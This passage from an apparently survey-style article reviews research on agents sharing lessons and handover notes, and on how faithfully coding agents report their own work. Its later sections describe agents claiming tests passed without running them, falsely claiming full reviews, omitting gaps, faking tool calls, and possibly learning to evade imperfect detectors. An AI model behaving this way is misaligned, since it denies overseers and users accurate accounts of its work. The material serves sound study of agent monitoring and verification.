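The paper's checks suggest that the GAIA result could also be luck. On 45 other GAIA questions, the researchers varied the merge margin and the number of lessons the system could fetch. Neither change altered which lessons the agent finally received, yet accuracy ranged from 46.7% to 57.8%. Differences due to chance shrink with the square root of the number of questions, so a gap of 11 points on 45 questions corresponds to about four points on 301, the size of the reported gain. The checks also don't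 show whether refusing doubtful merges helps.

Other agents' lessons seem to have helped more than an agent's own. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 50.8% with only shared lessons and 46.8% with only its own. The paper concludes the opposite, that local experience contributed more. In another test, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 55.0% as the group grew from two agents to eight, but the group's total experience also grew fourfold.

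### Sharing between users

Agents that work for different people can share how to do a task, but not what each person wants. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system built around this distinction. For example, coding agents might share the lesson that they should look up the user's naming convention before writing a function. In effect, they share the concept of a naming convention, while the convention itself comes from each user's own records.

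On recorded tasks from real websites, sharing raised the percentage of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points for four models, compared with using only the user's own history. Sharing added 4.1 points when users had no experience of the website and 1.3 points when their history covered about half of the tasks. It made no real difference when their history covered nearly all of the tasks.

The quality of shared lessons also depends on the work they come from. Replacing human demonstrations with agents' own attempts lowered the score by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. Nor did a larger collection of lessons help in one group of coding dialogues, where a system that edited and merged lessons ended with one shared lesson and scored 71.7, while a system that only added lessons ended with 493 and scored 68.6. The two systems' agents also had different local lessons, so the difference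 in scores cannot be attributed to the shared lessons alone.

Hu and colleagues also tried giving agents other users' preferences, labelled with their source. All four models did worse on the coding test with these preferences than with ShareMem. When the researchers audited failures, they found agents applying another user's preference despite the labels and an instruction not to.

### Learning from another model's lessons

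Most of these experiments pass lessons between sessions of the same model. In their study of research tasks, Li and colleagues also had GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0 exchange lessons. The table shows the change in score compared with having no lessons.

| Model doing the task | Lessons written by | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | itself | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| GLM-5.2 | LongCat-2.0 | −0.012 | −0.009 |
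| LongCat-2.0 | itself | −0.021 | −0.046 |
| LongCat-2.0 | GLM-5.2 | −0.049 | −0.067 |

Each model did better with its own lessons than with the other's, but LongCat would have done best with none. Li and colleagues conclude that lessons must be compatible with the model that reads them. A simpler explanation for GLM's result is that LongCat writes poor lessons. The best evidence for compatibility is that lessons that helped GLM hurt LongCat, but this evidence comes from transfer in only one direction between one pair of models.

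Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, found the opposite. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra write study guides from their attempts at artificial proof tasks, then tested the guides on 48 tasks with real proof-checking software. As a control, a model wrote a guide without seeing any attempts.

| Model solving the tasks | Study guide | Tasks solved |
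|---|---|---|
| Terra | Written without attempts | 36.1% |
| Terra | From Terra's attempts | 43.1% |
| Terra | From Sol's attempts | 51.4% |
| Sol | Written without attempts | 64.6% |
| Sol | From Sol's attempts | 72.9% |

Terra did better with Sol's guide than with its own. Over three runs, Terra's lead over the control with Sol's guide was more than three standard errors, while Sol's gain from its own guide was a little more than one. The control is a strength because it separates the value of experience from the value of having any guide. But Shu and colleagues did not give Terra a guide that Sol had written without attempts, and Sol might have written better advice from general knowledge alone.

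Exchanging skills between other pairs of models mostly helped. In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better with each other's written skills than with none in 11 of 12 cases, by 4.2 points on average, though a model's own skills still worked better on average. In *SpatialSkill* (2026), all eight transfers of a written manual for spatial puzzles helped, by 2.7 points on average. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 73.1% accuracy with skills drawn from several models' work, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model. When skills came from a single model, those from weaker models were more useful than those from stronger ones, possibly because the weaker models' records contained more mistakes to learn from.

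Lessons from another model are therefore often better than no lessons, but the evidence does not show when they will be better than the reader's own. Sol and Terra belong to one product family, so they may interpret advice more similarly than GLM and LongCat do. A model's lessons may also suit it because they address its own weaknesses, as DeepSeek's did. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the advice, a third model could reword the lessons without changing the advice. If the model that wrote the lessons then lost its advantage, the wording had mattered, much as "lack" had a meaning for Gemma that it did not have for people.

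### Whether a lesson is an explanation

The advice "Run a failing test several times" omits what happened and why the advice is good, so a reader cannot tell whether it applies to a test that takes six hours. DeepSeek's file comes closer to an explanation because it connects each recommendation to an event and a cause. XferAgent removes the task and the record before sharing a lesson, which protects private details but prevents other agents from checking the lesson against its source.

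Whoever writes a lesson also has to choose what to include before knowing who will read it. This is easier when one agent hands unfinished work to another. *Handoff Debt* (2026) gives an example of a structured handover note for coding agents. The note separates facts about the state of the work, such as which files have changed and the latest test result, from the first agent's own notes on the problem, the evidence, what remains uncertain and what to do next. This lets the reader see which statements rest only on the first agent's word.

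Short notes can still lose much of what an agent has learned. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that plays a game eight times and remembers everything with a chain of eight agents that each play once and leave a 300-character note. The chain played as well after eight games as the single agent did after about four. Depending on the model, 19% to 48% of the benefit of experience was lost in the notes. Lack of space cannot be the whole reason, since an agent given a 300-character statement of the rules almost always succeeded. The agents often had to write their notes before they had worked out the rules.

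A note can also record a problem in a way that no longer stops the next agent. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where one agent had correctly found a problem that should stop the next step. In 76.7% of cases where the handover deferred the problem to another owner, the problem no longer stopped the next agent. After several rounds of summarising, the figure was 97.2%. In the shop, "do not release until someone has checked for double charges" could become "possible double charges noted", and the release agent could mention the problem and release anyway.

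A receiver that could ask "must I wait for this?" might avoid such mistakes, but in all these experiments text passes only from sender to receiver. The receiver has slightly more control in one condition of *The Handoff Tax* (2026), where it reads the first model's record and writes its own summary. It can choose what it needs from the record but still can't ask about anything the record omits.

In *Socratic Students*, Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025) let a small student model ask a larger teacher model five questions about a mathematics or programming problem that the teacher could solve and the student usually could not. The teacher was told not to reveal the answer. After each reply, the student made several attempts at the problem, and the researchers recorded the probability that at least one of five attempts would be right. After five questions, this probability had risen by between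 0.78 and 0.85 in mathematics and between 0.47 and 0.65 in programming.

Much of this gain may come from the teacher's help rather than the student's choice of questions. The study has no condition in which the teacher offers five hints without being asked. The training results are better evidence that the questions matter. Ambati and colleagues sampled several possible questions at each turn, put each one to the teacher, and trained the student to prefer the question after which it solved the problem most often. With this training and feedback on an early attempt, students reached the untrained students' final score three questions sooner. In mathematics, feedback on a first attempt helped most before the student had asked any questions, but in programming it helped most midway through the questions.

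The teacher in these experiments explains a problem that both models can see, rather than its own past work, so the experiments don't test whether an agent's account of its past is true. A closer experiment would keep the coding agent's session open and let the release agent ask about the skipped test. The log could be used to check the agent's answer to "how often did it fail?", but checking its answer to "why did you skip it?" would need the kind of rerun described earlier, because the agent might invent a reason as readily in conversation as in a note.

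## Records of agents' work compared with their own reports

After a coding agent's session ends, nobody can question the agent, but researchers can still compare its report with its log. They have done this for thousands of sessions from developers' ordinary work. These records are good evidence of what agents report in practice, but weaker evidence of why, because nobody varied one condition at a time.

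### Three records in one vocabulary

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' plans, logs and self-reports in 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 logged actions. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection from developers who chose to publish their work with coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

A sentence such as "I'll fix the handler" cannot be compared directly with a command that edits a file. The researchers therefore sorted the plans, reports and logged actions into six types of action: reading, writing, executing, using the network, organising the work, and other. Fixed rules sorted the logged actions by tool and command. A small language model split the plans and reports into single steps and claims, which rules then sorted by wording.

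The researchers also matched each claim to at most one action in the log. If a claim named a file or a command, a rule looked for the first log entry that mentioned it. The model handled most of the other claims. Omission is the share of the log that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Suppose the log of the tax work in the shop contains eight actions: one look at the tax code, five runs of the payment test and two edits. The agent's report, "The test was flaky, so I skipped it", contains two claims. One can match a run of the test and the other the edit to the test file, so omission, the share of logged actions missing from the report, is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. In the 5,115 real sessions that had both a report and a log, omission averaged 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

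The researchers used the model, not people, to estimate how much of the log a reader could recover. They gave it only the report and asked it to list the actions by type. They scored the list with F1, which is 1 if the list has the right number of actions of every type and lower if it has too many or too few. The average score was 0.20.

### Whether leaving things out is a fault

A good summary leaves things out, and omission and F1 both depend heavily on length. The median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim counts for at most one action, so "I ran the payment test five times" would count as mentioning one run. Four claims about 59 actions therefore cannot bring omission below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. A list of four correct actions would get an F1 of only 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13, and the median F1 in the study was 0.14. The scores confirm that reports are short,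 which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept is inevitable, but they can't be used to distinguish a good summary from a bad one of the same length.

A reader rarely needs to know every file the agent opened. Changes that remain after the session and checks the agent never ran are more important. In the logs, 1,148 actions matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. The researchers did not calculate what share of these actions the agents reported, which would be a more useful measure. They found that the omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, but this difference is too small to serve as a warning sign.

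### Reports that move towards the plan

The second question was whether a report resembles what the agent did or what it had said it would do. Let P, L and R be the sequences of action types in the plan, the log and the report, and let |P| be the number of steps in P. LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two records share in the same order, ignoring anything in between. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|

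drift towards the plan = LCS(R, P)/|R| − LCS(R, L)/|R|

Suppose the coding agent plans to read the tax function, correct it and run the tests, so P is read, write, execute. Instead, it reads the function, runs the tests twice and then corrects the function, so L is read, execute, execute, write. The log contains at most two of the three planned steps in the planned order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The agent then reports "I corrected the tax function and ran the tests", which gives write, execute. The plan contains both steps in that order, but the log has them in the reverse order, so only one can match and drift is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. The agent did both things it reported, but most readers would wrongly conclude that it ran the tests on the corrected function.

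In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But drift rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in divergence, which means that reports resembled the plan more as the work departed further from it.

The formulas guarantee some of this pattern. Drift can be positive only when the work has departed from the plan, because if the log contains the whole plan in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also occurs in the log. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three records, which barely changed the result, but this does not remove the constraint. A better check would swap in reports from unrelated sessions and measure how much drift still rises with divergence. Without that check, a tendency to report the abandoned plan is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

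### How often reports are wrong

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims. They used the language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that the rules could not match. To test the model, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model accepted 66 of the claims, and the researchers accepted 36. The model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected, and rejected only seven that they accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The hand-coded sample does not give a rate either, because they chose it to cover the model's different verdicts, not to represent all claims.

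Individual cases still show how an agent's report can differ from the record of its work. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any of them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contains no upload.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used human annotation instead. One researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and a second verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%). A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went further than the records did, so the figure is not strictly a rate of falsehood.

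To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Some claims fall into more than one category.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
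| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent named one component as the cause of silent audio without isolating it |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "healthy" on the basis of a check of the old one |

Most of these claims accompany real work, which makes them harder to notice. Some also depend on the meaning of a word. One agent reported that its code was "all clean" because a checking tool had printed "No fixes applied". The tool can print that line even when it has found errors, since the line means only that the tool changed nothing. In one of the 435 sampled reports, an agent claimed to have built "infinite scroll", a list that keeps loading as the user moves down it, but its list had a "Load more" button. The log can show what the agent built, but deciding whether "infinite scroll" describes it requires a shared vocabulary.

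In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had reported inaccurately on its own work. This figure cannot be compared with the 37.2% because it is a share of visible disputes, not of reports, and so leaves out false reports that nobody noticed.

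Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of these episodes. Episodes of all kinds became rarer per user message, so the growing share does not mean that false reports became more common. The rise was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed code-editor and command-line sessions separately. Inaccurate reports make up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions, compared with 20.36% in code editors. The later months contain more command-line sessions, which probably explains part of the rise.

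These three studies use overlapping data, so their findings are not independent. Two use only SWE-chat, which also supplied 5,785 of Tang's sessions. Yang's 339 claims come from episodes that Tang's group had already identified.

### Reviews that agents did not finish

Field records often leave unclear what the agent should have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoided this problem with OverclaimBench, a controlled test in which every agent had a fixed set of files to review. The five tasks included auditing the security of a billing service, deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, and checking mathematical proofs. Each set of files was small enough for every proprietary model to hold all at once. Across 1,140 runs, eight proprietary models used their own companies' command-line tools and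 four open models used Claude Code.

The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped their review, so agents that left this out failed to answer the user's question. That makes the omission easier to fault here than in ordinary summaries.

The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent received even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. A language model then sorted the final reports, using a list of the files each agent had opened. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unopened files. In total, the reports misled the reader in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs.

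The table shows how seven of the twelve models differed. The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
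| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |

Gemini refused the three tasks that involved code, so its figures come from only 40 runs. Grok usually didn't mention the gap but rarely made a false claim, so a ranking that counted only false claims would put it far ahead of every other model. Opus 5 was never silent, but it often claimed a full review it had not done.

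The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but readers of an admission know to look further. These rates combine models and tasks of varying difficulty, so they do not measure the effect of the claim itself.

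The high overall rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, and made the collections large partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

### What delegation changes

An agent that passes part of its work to subagents has to rely on their reports. Smyth and colleagues ran the same tasks another 1,200 times with six Claude and GPT models, requiring delegation in half the runs and forbidding it in the rest.

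| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that misled the reader | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough and reduced the number of misleading reports, but agents almost stopped admitting gaps, so readers were less likely to be warned when a review was incomplete. When a report mentioned no gap, the review was incomplete 52% of the time without delegation (276 of 534 reports) and 31% of the time with it (183 of 588).

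The main agent may not have known about some of these gaps. A subagent might have skipped a file without saying so, or the main agent might have dropped the subagent's warning, as agents often do in handovers. The judge scored only the final review, so the experiment can't show which happened. Comparing each subagent's message with its log would show this. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

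### Detecting false completion reports

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which a program checked the final state of the company's database. In one kind of failure, an agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. Such false reports made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Agents may make fewer false claims when the listener can check them, although the telecom tasks also differed in other ways.

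Language models were poor at detecting these false reports. Advani measured how often each detector ranked a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a true one; guessing would score 50%. None of the five language-model judges exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages whether or not the task had succeeded. A simple classifier trained on words and pairs of words reached 83% on tasks outside its training data. Because it relies on the typical wording of false reports, it cannot identify which claim is false, and it might stop working when a new model writes differently.

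Checking each claim against the log gives more useful results. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which does this using GPT-6 Astra and their list of common problems. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in naturally sampled reports, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7%. They scored the results against their own annotations, so the figures leave out any unfaithful claims that both they and the detector missed.

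In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier on activations to recognise, while an agent is still working, that it is likely to report a task as complete when it is not. If the estimated risk is high, software prompts the agent to review its evidence. In three small open models, this reduced false completion reports by 40.6% on average. All the false reports in the training data came from tasks that the researchers had made impossible, so the classifier may partly have learnt to recognise blocked tasks.

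Yang and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to say less, and that one trained against an imperfect detector could learn to evade it. They suggest testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious. The method should give the work the same credit each time but score the reports differently.

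### Linking each claim to the log

Agents' reports would be easier to check if each claim linked to the record that supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that builds such links from a finished or ongoing session. The software keeps a copy of the log, which ordinary code divides into individual messages, commands and results. A language model then groups these into larger steps and adds labelled relations such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow these relations from a claim in the final report back to a file or a test result.

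In one of Kim and colleagues' two case studies, an agent added a function to a library for analysing networks. In its final status, the agent mentioned one successful test run. The links showed that there had been two, the second covering a correction the agent had made after the first. A language model chose the links, and the researchers warn that it can choose wrongly, so they keep the original records visible. They did not test whether reviewers find more errors with the software.

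In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), every claim has a type and a reference to its source. Ordinary code can check some types without a language model, such as claims about whether the agent called a tool, whether a file exists, or in what order events happened. For claims that need interpretation, a model decides whether the source fully supports them. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) adds that when the evidence is missing, the checking software should give no verdict instead of letting the claim pass.

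The references also have to work in copies of the log. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) shows that a correct finding can't be checked if an exported log no longer shows which record each reference points to. If the coding agent cites "run 4" of the payment test and the export renumbers the runs, the programmer may open the wrong one.

A claim about everything an agent did needs a complete record, preferably one that the agent's operator does not control. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) considers the claim that a person approves every external email. The agent's own log could omit an email that nobody approved, so the paper checks the claim against the records of the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, and of the server that grants approvals. If both records are complete, a single email without an approval refutes the claim. Agents can also interfere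 with their own records. Smyth and colleagues cite the research organisation METR's investigation of an incident in which agents hacked another company's systems. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

In its handover message, the coding agent used "so" to present the test runs as the reason for its edit. Even a complete and accurate log shows only that the runs came before the edit. Software could link "so" to a note in which the agent wrote "this is flaky, I'll skip it", but that note is also the agent's own account. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that agents' stated reasons can be plausible justifications that did not determine what they did. Testing the stated reason requires changing the circumstances to see whether the agent still makes the edit, or examining the model's activations.

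### Why reports fail

Tang and colleagues could not determine from the conversation what caused 48.17% of the inaccurate self-reports they found. When an agent writes "all tests pass" without running them, the log could look the same whether the agent confused its plan with its work, lost track during a long session, or learnt that such sentences earn approval.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations that involve training, but they tested neither. Graders may have rewarded reports that looked successful without checking the work, so that admitting a gap lowered the score. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, and so never learned that the difference mattered. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and then trained models to admit when a task was impossible.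 The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench still misled the reader. Training on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

Almost all of this evidence concerns coding agents, whose actions leave unusually complete records. The field studies also cover only developers who published their sessions, so private company projects are missing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for similar data from other kinds of work. One large collection of recordings from agents that operate phone apps included every tap and its screen position, but nothing the agents wrote about what they were doing.
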